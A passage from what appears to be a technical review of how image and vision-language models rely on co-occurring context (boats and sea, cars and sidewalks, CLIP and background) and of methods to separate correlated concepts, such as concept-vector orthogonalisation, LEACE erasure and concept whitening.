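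In the invented collection of 1,000 images, 155 show sea without a boat, and a network can learn from these that the sea is not the boat. A dataset of photographs chosen for their boats, trains and other objects probably has few such images. Without those 155, sea would appear in 90% of the boat images and in no others. A network could then label all sea as boat and still never wrongly detect a boat in an image without one.

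Kamalzare and colleagues added about 10,000 photographs of scenes typical of boats or trains but without either object. Outline accuracy rose by up to 26% for boats and 20% for trains, which suggests that the lack of such photographs had caused much of the confusion. Later studies continued to use boats and water as a test case. *Railroad is not a Train* (2021) used separate labels for water, railway tracks and platforms to measure how often methods mistook these surroundings for the object. *Separate and Conquer* (2024) reports a 79% lower ratio of false to correct detections for boats than an earlier method.

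### What each edit isolates

A network that depends on context can miss a keyboard because there is no monitor nearby, or report a keyboard that isn't there because there is a monitor. Different image edits test for these two failures, and each can give misleading results for different reasons.

| Edit | What it tests | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a companion and fill the gap | Whether the network recognises the object without it | Smears or repeated texture in the filled area |
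| Remove the object and keep its surroundings | Whether the surroundings alone produce the label | Shadows, reflections or edges left behind |
| Replace the background | Whether the label survives in a new place | Mismatched lighting, clutter, or changes to the object |
| Replace the object | Whether an unfitting object is harder to name | A badly drawn or less familiar replacement |
| Cover the background with grey | How much the object reveals by itself | An image unlike those in training |
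| Paste in a second object | Whether a new companion changes the label | Visible seams, or a covered part of the first object |

The best safeguard is a control edit that leaves the same editing traces without changing the relation between the object and its surroundings. For example, replacing a laptop on a desk with another laptop shows how much harm the editing alone does.

Editing test images shows what a trained network depends on, but not how that dependence arose. It complements the balanced probing described earlier, which removes correlations from the images used to fit a concept vector.

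### Removing cars from street scenes

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) removed one object at a time from photographs. They cut each object out along its annotated outline and used a separate network to fill the hole with plausible background.

They first tested a classifier that detects the 80 COCO objects. If it really recognises keyboards, a photograph that has lost its monitor but kept its keyboard should score at least as high for "keyboard" as one that has lost the keyboard:

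score(monitor removed) ≥ score(keyboard removed)

In one photograph, the keyboard score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed and the monitors present, but 1.99 with the monitors removed and the keyboard present. Across all classes, removing at least one companion broke the rule in 34% of cases. This figure overstates the typical effect because photographs with many companions have more chances to break the rule. When Shetty and colleagues used the average score over all companion removals, the figure was 24%. Counting a failure on any single removal, the classifier for computer mice broke the rule in more than 90% of cases, although its average precision on ordinary photographs was 0.88. A classifier can therefore be accurate while depending heavily on context, as long as the test photographs have the same context as the training photographs.

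Shetty and colleagues tested a segmentation network on ADE20K. They scored each predicted region by its overlap with the true one, and counted how often removing an object changed this score by more than a set amount. Removing a car changed the score for road in 21% of cases and for sidewalk in 22%. In some photographs, the network labelled part of the road as sidewalk once the car was gone. Removing a plant changed the score for its pot in 50% of cases, but this is easier to understand, because an empty pot looks like a rubbish bin.

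Most removals had no effect on most classes. Shetty and colleagues take this as evidence against editing artifacts, which they would expect to disturb every class. The argument is weaker for cars and roads because a car stands on the road, so the area filled in after its removal usually borders the region whose score changes.

Unedited photographs provide a better check. The table compares the overlap scores for road and sidewalk in these photographs between the original network and one also trained on images with objects removed.

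| Network | Road, with cars | Road, without cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Sidewalk, without cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Trained with removals | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Streets without cars may be harder to segment for other reasons, such as narrower roads or unusual surfaces. But the second network improved only on the images without cars, so dependence on cars probably explains part of the original gap. Most of the gap remains, either because the training removed only some of the dependence or because these streets are harder to segment.

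In another test, Shetty and colleagues trained a network to outline only cars, roads and sidewalks, using just the images that contained at least two of the three. Compared with training on all the images, its score on photographs with only one of them fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Its score on photographs with several also fell, from 0.80 to 0.71, probably because it had a third fewer training images. The larger drop on single objects suggests that the network came to depend on the other objects because at least one of them was always present in training.

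The method can't test sky and sea. Shetty and colleagues excluded both from removal because they are so large that the filling network would have to generate most of the image.

### Blocking regions inside CLIP

Large regions are easier to test if researchers leave the picture alone and block the region inside the network. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter*, a CVPR 2026 paper, do this for CLIP. CLIP labels an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a ship" and choosing the most similar. Their method, which they call CCI, works as follows:

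1. Divide the image into patches and group the patches with similar activations into seven clusters. In a seaside photograph, one cluster might cover the sky and another the sea.
2. Choose a label and measure the cosine similarity between its vector and the image's vector.
3. Block one cluster, so that the part of the network that summarises the image can't draw on those patches, and measure the similarity again.
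4. Repeat for every cluster, and divide each cluster's drop in similarity by the sum of all the drops.

Suppose a photograph of a car in water has only three clusters, and its similarity to "ship" is 0.30. Blocking the water lowers it to 0.22, blocking the sky to 0.27, and blocking the car to 0.29. The drops are 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01, so the water accounts for 67% of the total, the sky for 25% and the car for 8%. (These numbers are invented.)

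To check the results, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise and measured how quickly CLIP's accuracy fell. On ImageNet, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the next best method. A lower area means that the method was better at finding the pixels CLIP's accuracy depends on.

The blocking may not isolate a region completely. It applies in every layer according to the main paper, but only in the last block according to the supplement. If the supplement is right, earlier layers have already mixed information between patches, so a patch of water may contain information about the car and vice versa.

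The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* includes a real example of a car in water. On NICO, a dataset that shows objects in varied settings, CLIP was right 88% of the time but did far worse on a few combinations of object and setting, including this one. The important regions were on the car when CLIP labelled the image correctly, but on the water and sky when it labelled it "ship".

The example fits the idea that CLIP links both sky and sea to ships, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The map for the wrong answer shows which parts of the image support the word "ship", and a car is unlikely to support that word in any photograph. Water and sky might support "ship" just as strongly in the images that CLIP labelled correctly, with the car outweighing them. Computing the "ship" map for both sets of images would test this. A better test would be to replace the water with a road and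 see whether CLIP then labels the same car correctly.

### Why a drop in accuracy is not proof

Many researchers infer that a model relies on background when its accuracy is lower in unusual settings. The CounterAnimals benchmark divides photographs of animals into an "easy" set with common backgrounds and a "hard" set with less common ones. CLIP mislabelled 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set.

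Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to investigate what caused the errors. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions supporting the wrong label overlapped more with the background than with the foreground. By this measure, background caused 6.23% of the errors in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set. Most errors were confusions between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. They also found that CLIP could reach a correct label by relying on the background instead of the object. For example, it identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the water around it.

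The two percentages are nearly the same, but they are shares of different numbers of errors. As shares of all images, background-driven errors rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. This 1.4-point increase accounts for about a tenth of the 14.5-point accuracy gap, so the main conclusion holds if the errors were classified correctly.

One reason to doubt that classification is that the program that outlined the foreground was prompted for both the named animal and any "foreground objects". An error caused by an accompanying object, such as a bucket beside the animal, therefore counts as a foreground error, even though co-occurrence would make a model depend on such objects.

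Second, a change of background can cause an error even if the new background doesn't support the wrong label. Suppose a forest normally helps CLIP tell a chimpanzee from a siamang, a kind of gibbon. If the chimpanzee is in a living room instead, CLIP might choose "siamang" from the face alone. CCI would attribute the error to the face and count it as a confusion between similar animals, although the change of background caused it. Neither a fall in accuracy nor attention to the foreground is enough to show whether CLIP relied on the background.

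### Twenty backgrounds for the same object

Comparing the same object in different places avoids some of these problems. For their COVAR benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place each object in 20 settings, including a beach, a railway track and a living room. They then shrank, rotated, flipped and otherwise altered these 33,000 images, for a total of 396,000.

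New backgrounds lowered the accuracy of one CLIP model by 23.8 points on average, though some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points. Errors caused by the background made up 15.6% of all errors, more than twice the share in CounterAnimals. The wrong answers often matched the setting. For example, the model labeled a small elephant on a railway track as a freight car and a spider on a beach as a crab.

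The most common predictions for each setting show a similar pattern, but only some are informative. On railway tracks they included "bullet train" and "freight car", neither of which is among the 33 classes, so every such answer was wrong. Against the sky they were "vulture" and "airship", which are among the 33, so some of those answers must be right. These two classes might be predicted most often just because they are easy to recognise there.

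Agarwal and colleagues compared 18 versions of CLIP and similar models. The last column of the table is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that came from the background.

| Model and training data | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors as share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
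| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |

Among models trained on the same dataset, larger ones made fewer errors overall but about as many background-driven errors as smaller ones. If the table included all 18 models, its last column would range from about 5.5% to 16%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models which divide the image into smaller patches rely less on background. This holds for two models trained on a collection called DataComp, but the first two models in the table have almost the same rate despite their different patch sizes.

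The 23.8-point drop is much larger than the 7.5% of images with background-driven errors. This could be because CCI misses cases like the chimpanzee in the living room, or because the editor damaged the objects. In a study, 41 participants rated how well the editor preserved the objects at 4.86 out of 5, but small changes that people overlook could still affect CLIP. COVAR has no control in which the editor replaces a background with another of the same kind, such as one forest with another.

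### When context should change the answer

Shrinking the objects had the largest effect on background-driven errors, roughly doubling their share in most models. Relying on the background may be reasonable here, because when an object is too small to see clearly, its surroundings are good evidence of what it is.

The invented collection shows how much weight the surroundings deserve. Boats appear in 45 of the 200 images with sea and 5 of the 800 without it, so the odds of a boat are 45 to 155 with sea and 5 to 795 without. The best estimate multiplies these odds by the evidence from the object itself:

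odds of a boat = odds in this setting × how strongly the shape favours a boat

| Evidence from the shape | Probability of a boat, with sea | Probability of a boat, without sea |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred (20 to 1 for a boat) | 85% | 11% |
| Clear (10,000 to 1 for a boat) | Over 99.9% | 98% |

A network that labels a blurred shape "boat" at sea but not in a car park is making the best guess for this collection of images. It will miss some boats on trailers, but it would make more mistakes if it ignored the setting. When a boat is clearly visible, the setting should hardly matter, so a network that misses it in a car park has failed to recognise it.

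Shetty and colleagues' classifier received images of 256 by 256 pixels, in which a computer mouse may be only a few pixels wide, so using the keyboard to find it may be sensible. But labeling a car "ship" is a failure when the car fills much of the picture. The best test therefore varies both the object's setting and its visibility.

### A ham in the office

In *COOCO*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on objects taken out of their usual surroundings. They took 1,862 photographs from COCO, erased one object from each, and used an image generator to put another in its place. The new object fitted the scene well, moderately or badly, as measured by the cosine between word vectors for the object and the scene. In one office photograph, for example, a large piece of ham replaced a laptop. They chose replacements of similar real-world size. As a control, they also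 replaced objects with new ones of the same kind.

They then asked six models, including Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, to name the object in a marked area. They added visual noise to the object, its surroundings or both. The table shows approximate accuracy, averaged over the models.

| Object in the marked area | Clear view | Object half hidden by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 |
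| New object of the same kind | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Different object, good fit | 0.5 | Near 0 |
| Different object, moderate or poor fit | 0.4 | Near 0 |

The control suggests that editing alone did little to lower accuracy. But most of the drop in the first column occurs when the laptop is replaced with a different object that also belongs in an office, rather than with a new laptop. Choosing an object that fits the scene poorly lowers accuracy by only another 0.1, so the larger drop must have some other cause. The replacements may be less familiar than COCO's everyday objects, harder to draw, or easier to name in several acceptable ways. Merlo and colleagues also note that the models may have trained on the original COCO photographs, which would help with the original objects.

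When the view is clear, a scene that doesn't fit the object has a modest effect. Adding noise to the surroundings of objects that didn't fit their scene slightly improved a second score, which measures how well the answer matches both the image and the correct name. This suggests the surroundings had been misleading the models.

When noise covered the object completely, the models did best if the surroundings stayed clear and the hidden object was the original or another of the same kind. They could name a hidden laptop from the office around it, which is a useful inference. This strategy fails when the hidden object is a ham, but any strategy would, because nothing visible in the office indicates a ham.

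Merlo and colleagues also measured how much of the smallest model's attention went to the object. Attention weights determine how much each part of the image contributes to the next layer. Objects that didn't fit the scene received more attention even when the model misnamed them, so the model may have encoded the mismatch without identifying the object. But new objects of the same kind also received slightly more attention than the originals, so some of the extra attention may be a response to the editing.

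### Inferring the scene from one object

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, asked the reverse question of whether models can infer the surroundings from a single object. They used grey to cover everything in each photograph except one object, then asked two models, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5, what type of scene the photograph showed. There were eight possible scenes, including kitchen, bedroom and coast, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

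| Task | LLaVA, full image | LLaVA, object only | InternVL, full image | InternVL, object only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the scene | 96.2% | 58.6% | 97.0% | 53.4% |
| Name the object | 62% | 71% | 91% | 76% |

When Vilas and colleagues counted as correct any scene in which the object appeared in their dataset, accuracy with only the object visible rose to about 85% for both models. Many of the answers first marked wrong were therefore reasonable, such as placing a lamp in a bedroom when it came from a living room. From the object alone, LLaVA distinguished indoor from outdoor scenes 93.8% of the time and InternVL did so 85.0% of the time.

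Two measures of co-occurrence predicted which objects revealed their scene. Frequency is the share of a scene's images that contain the object, and specificity is the share of the object's images that come from the scene. If we treat "sea" as a scene in the invented collection, sky has a frequency of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.36, while boat has a frequency of 0.225 and a specificity of 0.90. Specificity was the strongest predictor in both models. For LLaVA, increasing it by one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. Dividing specificity by the scene's overall share of images gives the ratio inside the PMI formula, so for a given scene, the most specific objects also have the highest PMI.

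The models' visual parts may not have learned these links from photographs, since a vision-language model could recognise a stove and use knowledge from text to answer "kitchen". Vilas and colleagues tested the underlying language models with only the object's name and no picture. Under the more generous scoring, LLaVA's language model named the right scene 79% of the time and InternVL's 94%. But when the full models misnamed the object in a picture, LLaVA still named the scene correctly 42% of the time and InternVL 31%, so at least part of the inference apparently doesn't depend on the object's name.

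The results for naming objects are harder to interpret. Removing the background improved LLaVA's accuracy but lowered InternVL's. Each question offered the correct object and seven others typical of the other scenes, so a model shown the full image could find the answer simply by matching it to the scene, which may partly explain InternVL's 91%. The question also didn't specify which object in the full image to name, and this may have lowered LLaVA's accuracy.

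Vilas and colleagues also measured how much removing the background changed the object's representation. They computed the cosine similarity between the activations for the patches the object covered, before and after the removal. It averaged 0.57 for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL. The object's pixels were the same in both images, so its representation depends on what surrounds it. Objects whose representations changed less were more likely to reveal their scene, even after allowing for their size.

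A flat grey background is unusual too, so a cosine of 0.57 doesn't measure the effect of familiar surroundings alone. A useful control would move a kitchen object into a different kitchen and then into a forest. If the representation changed much more in the forest, the kind of scene would matter. If it changed equally in both, the model might just be mixing in whatever is nearby.

### Does web-scale data remove the dependence?

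A network trained on hundreds of millions of images has seen many objects in unusual combinations, which might make it rely less on the usual ones. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested this with CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web.

They had no labels for the objects in these images, so they counted words in the captions. They removed words such as "the", reduced the rest to their basic forms, and kept the 21,718 that appeared more than 10,000 times. They then calculated the PMI of every pair.

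Raw counts would have mixed up the effect of a rare pair with the effect of a rare word, because rare pairs often contain rare words and CLIP is already known to do worse on concepts that are rare in its training data. PMI adjusts for how common each word is, so a common word like "dog" can have both high-PMI and low-PMI partners. It doesn't separate the two effects completely, because common words can't reach a very high PMI, as with "sky" in the invented collection. But this would probably weaken the result, since it puts more rare words among the high-PMI pairs, where CLIP should do best.

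The first test used 200,000 artificial images. Each showed an object from an ImageNet class with an "accessory", a second thing that isn't an ImageNet class. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator drew it. CLIP then classified the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. A correlation this high must describe averages over groups of images, not single answers.

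The image generator is a possible source of error. It was also trained on photographs, so it may draw a broom less convincingly beside something that brooms rarely appear with. Qu and Xie acknowledge this limitation, and their second test reduces it. They took real ImageNet photographs and pasted a small picture of an accessory, at most 10% of the photograph's size, in a random place. The main object's pixels therefore stayed the same except where the accessory covered them. The gap was still 10 points, with a correlation of 0.75.

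This is good evidence that an accessory's usual associations affect how CLIP labels a visible object. It doesn't show whether low-PMI accessories lower accuracy or high-PMI ones raise it by acting as hints. Pasting in a plain grey patch instead would provide a neutral baseline. If accuracy fell below that baseline with both kinds of accessory, but further with low-PMI ones, the loss would come mainly from unfamiliar pairings.

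Larger models did only slightly better. On the artificial images, the gap fell from 14.8 points in the smallest CLIP model to 13.4 in the largest. Further training on pasted images reduced the gap on new pasted images from 10 points to 1, but barely changed the relationship between PMI and accuracy on the artificial images. CLIP may have learned to ignore pasted patches rather than to recognise objects regardless of what appears with them.

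Qu and Xie also tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP to process images and a language model to answer questions. One version used a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, and the other used OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is not public. For each question, they averaged the PMI of the words in the question and its correct answer.

| Questions | Gap with LAION CLIP | Correlation | Gap with OpenAI CLIP | Correlation |
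|---|---|---|---|---|
| About text in images (TextVQA) | 15 points | 0.70 | 10 points | 0.76 |
| Open-ended (VQAv2) | 15 points | 0.62 | 13 points | 0.73 |

These results are weaker evidence about vision, because nobody changed the images. When the words in a question often go together, the model may be able to answer easily without using the image. For example, a language model can answer "blue" to a question about the colour of the sky from text alone. Comparing these scores with the same model's scores when it receives no image would show how much of the gap comes from language.

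Qu and Xie also conclude that LLaVA tends to answer "yes" when the words in a question often occur together, whatever the image shows. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.77 between PMI and the rate of "yes" answers, but it covers only questions whose correct answer is "yes". Better recognition of familiar pairs would produce the same correlation. Testing the claim requires questions whose correct answer is "no", such as the one suggested earlier about sea in photographs of open sky. If false "yes" answers also became more common as PMI rose, better recognition could not explain the increase.

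Captions are also an imperfect record of what photographs contain, as Qu and Xie acknowledge. People seldom mention the sky in a picture of the sea, so "sky" and "sea" could have a low PMI in captions even if most photographs of the sea also show the sky. A test based on captions would then treat one of the most familiar combinations in the images as unusual.

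## Can correlated concepts be pulled apart?

If the vectors for sky and sea overlap because the two appear in the same photographs, researchers can try to separate them after training by adjusting the vectors or editing the network's activations. They can also train the network with a different design or on different images.

### Forcing concept vectors apart

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* takes the first approach, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties don't look alike, but both appear mostly on men, so their vectors point in similar directions. Adding the necktie vector to a face's activations may also give the face facial hair.

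The researchers first fit each vector on its own by minimising:

‖Z − t wᵀ − b‖²

Z holds the activations, with one row per image. The label t is 1 for images with the concept and −1 for the others, w is the concept vector, and b is a constant. The best w points in the same direction as the difference of averages described earlier, so it also picks up correlated concepts.

They then adjust all the vectors together, with a penalty for any pair that isn't perpendicular:

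loss = fitting loss + α × ‖C Cᵀ − I‖²

C has one concept vector per row, each of length 1, so C Cᵀ is the table of their cosines. I is the table that perpendicular vectors would give, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.8 add 2 × 0.8², or 1.28, to the penalty. The researchers give chosen pairs more weight by multiplying their entries by a number β before squaring, so a β of 100 makes a pair's penalty 10,000 times as large.

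A vector also has to keep pointing towards its concept. The researchers checked this with AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher along the vector than a random image without it. Chance is 0.5. In two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, the vectors became nearly perpendicular within 300 rounds of adjustment. Average AUROC usually rose at first and then settled slightly below its starting value. In VGG16, "pale skin" gained the most and "young" lost the most. Very large values of α made the vectors perpendicular, but AUROC fell steeply because they no longer represented their concepts.

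The researchers also tested artificial birds from the FunnyBirds dataset, where they could set the correlation. Each beak had a 70% chance of appearing with one tail and a 15% chance of appearing with each of two others. For one beak, subtracting averages would give a vector containing 0.55 of its usual tail (0.70 − 0.15), even in a network that kept beaks and tails separate. The adjustment again made the vectors nearly perpendicular with little loss of AUROC.

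As with the red triangles in Elements, these experiments don't show whether the original overlap came from training or probing, because each used the same dataset for both.

### Are perpendicular vectors discovered or imposed?

A layer with hundreds of dimensions can easily fit 40 perpendicular vectors, and the penalty pushes the vectors towards that arrangement whatever the network has learned. Some concepts arguably shouldn't be perpendicular. For example, CelebA has labels for both "goatee" and "no beard", which are opposed by definition, but the penalty discourages their vectors from pointing in opposite directions.

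Sky and sea pose a similar problem if they share real content. In the four-number layer from the first section, sky was (2, 0, 1, 0) and sea was (2, 0, 0, 1). Their cosine of 0.8 came from the first number, which represents the smooth blue surface. The closest perpendicular pair points along (2, 0, 2, −1) and (2, 0, −1, 2). Both vectors still contain the blue surface, and their cosine is 0 only because each now includes a negative amount of the other concept's own feature.

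This could make the sky vector worse. Suppose a later layer detects sea from the fourth number alone. Adding the original sky vector to an image wouldn't affect that detector, but adding the perpendicular one would make it less likely to detect sea.

The adjustment works better when the network keeps the concepts separate. In the worked example where unbalanced images produced a cosine of 0.70 from perpendicular directions, the sea vector was off by 27 degrees and the sky vector by 18. Replacing them with the closest perpendicular pair reduces the errors to about 4 degrees. If the network's own directions had a cosine of 0.3, the adjusted vectors would be off by about 5 and 12 degrees. That is still an improvement, but their cosine of 0 would hide the real relation between the concepts.

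One reply to this objection is to judge a vector by its effect on the output. If moving along the necktie vector adds a necktie and nothing else, the vector is useful even if its angle to the other vectors was imposed.

The researchers tested this with an image generator, trained on CelebA, that encodes a face as a list of numbers and redraws the face from them. Adding the original necktie vector produced neckties but also mustaches and eyeglasses. The adjusted vector added a necktie and changed the face much less. This evidence consists of example images, and equal steps along the two vectors may not have equally strong effects on the necktie. A stricter test would match the strength of the necktie across the two vectors, then measure how often a mustache appeared with each.

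Their second test provides better evidence because they created the correlations themselves. They put a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of people with blond hair and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier would learn to treat the timestamp as a sign of blond hair. They also put a white box on 50% of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without. They then removed the timestamp's influence by subtracting the activations along its vector.

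With the original vector, accuracy improved slightly on photographs with timestamps but fell sharply on clean photographs. The vector probably contained some of the evidence for blond hair, since most timestamps were on photographs of blond people. With the adjusted vector, accuracy was good on both sets.

This supports the reply for a timestamp and a box, which have no meaning in common. A similar test for sky and sea would add the sky vector to a picture of a field and check whether any sea appeared. The picture should become bluer, because skies are blue. Sea is also blue, which would raise the cosine similarity between the sky and sea vectors, but a bluer field would not count as sea appearing in the picture.

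### Erasing one concept can damage another

Removing the timestamp is an example of concept erasure, which edits activations so that a classifier can no longer detect a concept in them. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept's label. The paper's experiments use language models, but the proof applies to any activations.

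The method, also called LEACE, makes the smallest edit that meets this condition:

x′ = x − W⁺ P W (x − mean)

W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions. P selects the part responsible for the concept's correlation with the activations, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a simpler method, which deletes a concept by steering the activations, gives the same result if the activations already have a mean of zero, equal variance and no correlations.

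The invented collection shows why erasing sky can damage sea. Suppose the layer represents sky and sea as perpendicular directions of length 1, with no noise. LEACE gives every image the same position along the sky direction, but it also has to move the images along the sea direction.

| Images | Number | Position along sea | Position after erasing sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea and sky | 180 | 1 | 0.84 |
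| Sea without sky | 20 | 1 | 1.16 |
| Sky without sea | 320 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Neither | 480 | 0 | 0.16 |

The average position is now 0.20 for images with and without sky, so a linear classifier can't use position to detect sky. But the gap between a typical sea photograph, which includes sky, and a photograph with neither sea nor sky has shrunk from 1 to 0.68. With noise, some of those sea photographs would become harder to recognise.

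Some information about sky also remains. Sea images at position 0.84 contain sky, and those at 1.16 don't. A non-linear classifier could correctly classify all 1,000 images by whether they contain sky.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable when two concepts are correlated. If an edit leaves a linear signal for sea, it can't hide sky from linear classifiers both across the whole collection and within each of two groups, images with sea and images without it. Sky appears in 90% of the images with sea and 40% of the others, so the signal for sea is also evidence of sky. To cancel that evidence across the collection, the edit must introduce differences between images with and without sky within the groups.

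Damage to sea after erasing sky therefore doesn't show that the network entangles them. In this example, their directions were perpendicular from the start.

He and colleagues tested erasure on 19,237 chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. They erased the tube signal from the activations of RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. They also tested their own version of LEACE that removes only the tube signal found among images with the same diagnosis. The table gives AUROC.

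| Task | Original | LEACE | Erasure within diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detect a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detect a tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE degraded the linear classifier most. Before erasure, this classifier detected treated collapsed lungs more easily than untreated ones, but afterwards it detected the untreated ones more easily. The sea example shows the same pattern, with the common combination moving to 0.84 and the rare one to 1.16.

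Erasure within diagnoses avoided about three-quarters of the linear loss without making the tube easier to detect overall. In the sea example, it would leave positions along the sea direction unchanged and set the position along the sky direction to 0.9 for every sea image and 0.4 for every other image, the shares of each group that contain sky. A classifier could still predict sky from sea, but the activations would provide no further information about sky.

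The benefit of erasing within groups depends on how strong the correlation is. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of CelebA attributes in four networks, including CLIP and DINOv2. Erasing within groups clearly helped for the most correlated third of the pairs, but was slightly worse than LEACE for the least correlated third. Across all pairs, the improvement didn't pass the statistical test they had chosen in advance. Non-linear classifiers could still detect the erased attribute well after either method.

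*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces SPLICE, which later papers call SPLINCE. It erases one concept while protecting a second by keeping the covariance between the activations and the second concept's label. In tests on text, it tended to preserve accuracy better when the two concepts were highly correlated. But He and colleagues point out that it removes the same direction as LEACE, so linear classifiers retrained without regularisation make the same predictions after either method. On the X-rays, the scores of retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods.

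### When correlated labels teach one concept twice

Training a network to recognise each concept separately may not avoid these problems. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as the colour and shape of a bird's bill, then uses only those predictions to predict the species. Its labels usually apply to the whole image and don't mark where each concept is.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, found that a concept-based model can predict a concept even when the image doesn't show it. When they removed the bill from a photograph of a bird, the model still confidently predicted the bill's features. For two of those features, it remained confident even with the whole head missing.

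They generated images containing two to four solid shapes, drawn from six types, and varied how strongly the appearance of a torus (a ring) was correlated with that of an icosphere (a ball with flat faces). They then tested the model on images in which all the shapes were uncorrelated. Accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when there were fewer training images, but accuracy for the torus never fell. The torus was apparently easier to learn, so the model used it to predict both shapes.

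They also trained models on pairs of shapes that always appeared together. The table shows four of the 15 pairs.

| Pair | Accuracy for the first | Accuracy for the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% | 144.5% |
| Cone and torus | 67.2% | 77.5% | 144.7% |
| Cylinder and torus | 46.9% | 99.3% | 146.2% |
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | 142.6% |

The individual accuracies vary widely, but the sums lie between 142.6% and 146.2% for all 15 pairs. We would expect this if the model gave the same answer for both shapes in nearly every image. Exactly one answer would be right whenever an image contained only one of the two shapes, so the sum would be 100% plus the share of images with both shapes or neither, assuming the model got those right. The model seems to have learned a single detector for each pair. In some pairs the detector followed one shape, and in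 others a mixture of both.

Accuracy also fell for other concepts. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy for cylinders dropped to 77.2%, although cylinders weren't correlated with either shape. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the model failed to learn visual features that cubes and cylinders normally share. Training a separate network for each shape raised cylinder accuracy by 21 percentage points but didn't solve the problem for the correlated pairs.

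Ordinary test accuracy can hide these failures, so Heidemann and colleagues recommend comparing a model's accuracy on images that contain only one of the concepts with its accuracy on images that contain both or neither.

### Giving rare combinations more weight

Images with only one of the two concepts are also useful for training. Heidemann and colleagues gave them more weight in the loss. At a correlation of 0.88, a weight of 12 raised accuracy for the icosphere from 93.4% to 97.0%. At 0.94, a weight of 14 raised it from 71.9% to 80.6%. Neither result matched the accuracy of a model trained on uncorrelated shapes.

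In the invented collection, we could balance sky and sea by giving each of the 20 images of sea without sky a weight of 9 and each of the 320 images of sky without sea a weight of 1.5. Images with sky would then make up half the total weight of the images with sea and half that of the images without sea. But the network would still have only 20 different examples of sea without sky, and it might memorise them. Adding new photographs avoids this problem. Kamalzare and colleagues, for example, added scenes of water without boats.

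### Giving each concept its own axis

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, change the network itself. They replace one of its standard normalisation steps with a module that computes:

new activations = Qᵀ W (z − mean)

As in LEACE, W makes the activations uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Q then rotates them so that example images of each named concept score as high as possible on that concept's axis. The network continues training with the module in place, so its other layers can adapt. Chen and colleagues report that this training takes at most one additional pass through the data and leaves accuracy about the same.

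Whitening requires more than perpendicular vectors, because activations along different axes must also be uncorrelated across the dataset. Two uncorrelated axes can't both perfectly match concepts that are correlated. In the invented collection, the labels for sky and sea have a correlation of 0.4, so if the axes share the error equally, each can have a correlation of at most 0.98 with its label. For labels with a correlation of 0.89, the limit would be 0.85. The mismatch is therefore small for sky and sea but substantial for concepts that rarely appear apart.

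An axis named after a concept may also represent something else. In an early layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. Chen and colleagues explain that an early layer can't represent anything as complex as an airplane, so the axis represents simpler features. Some of those features appear to come from the sky. So an axis can be perpendicular to all the other named axes and still respond to its concept's usual surroundings.

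### Separating factors without labels

Networks can also be trained to separate concepts without labels. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Some versions are trained so that each number tends to control one property, such as size or colour. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, tested whether this approach can still separate correlated properties, in a study that included 4,260 models.

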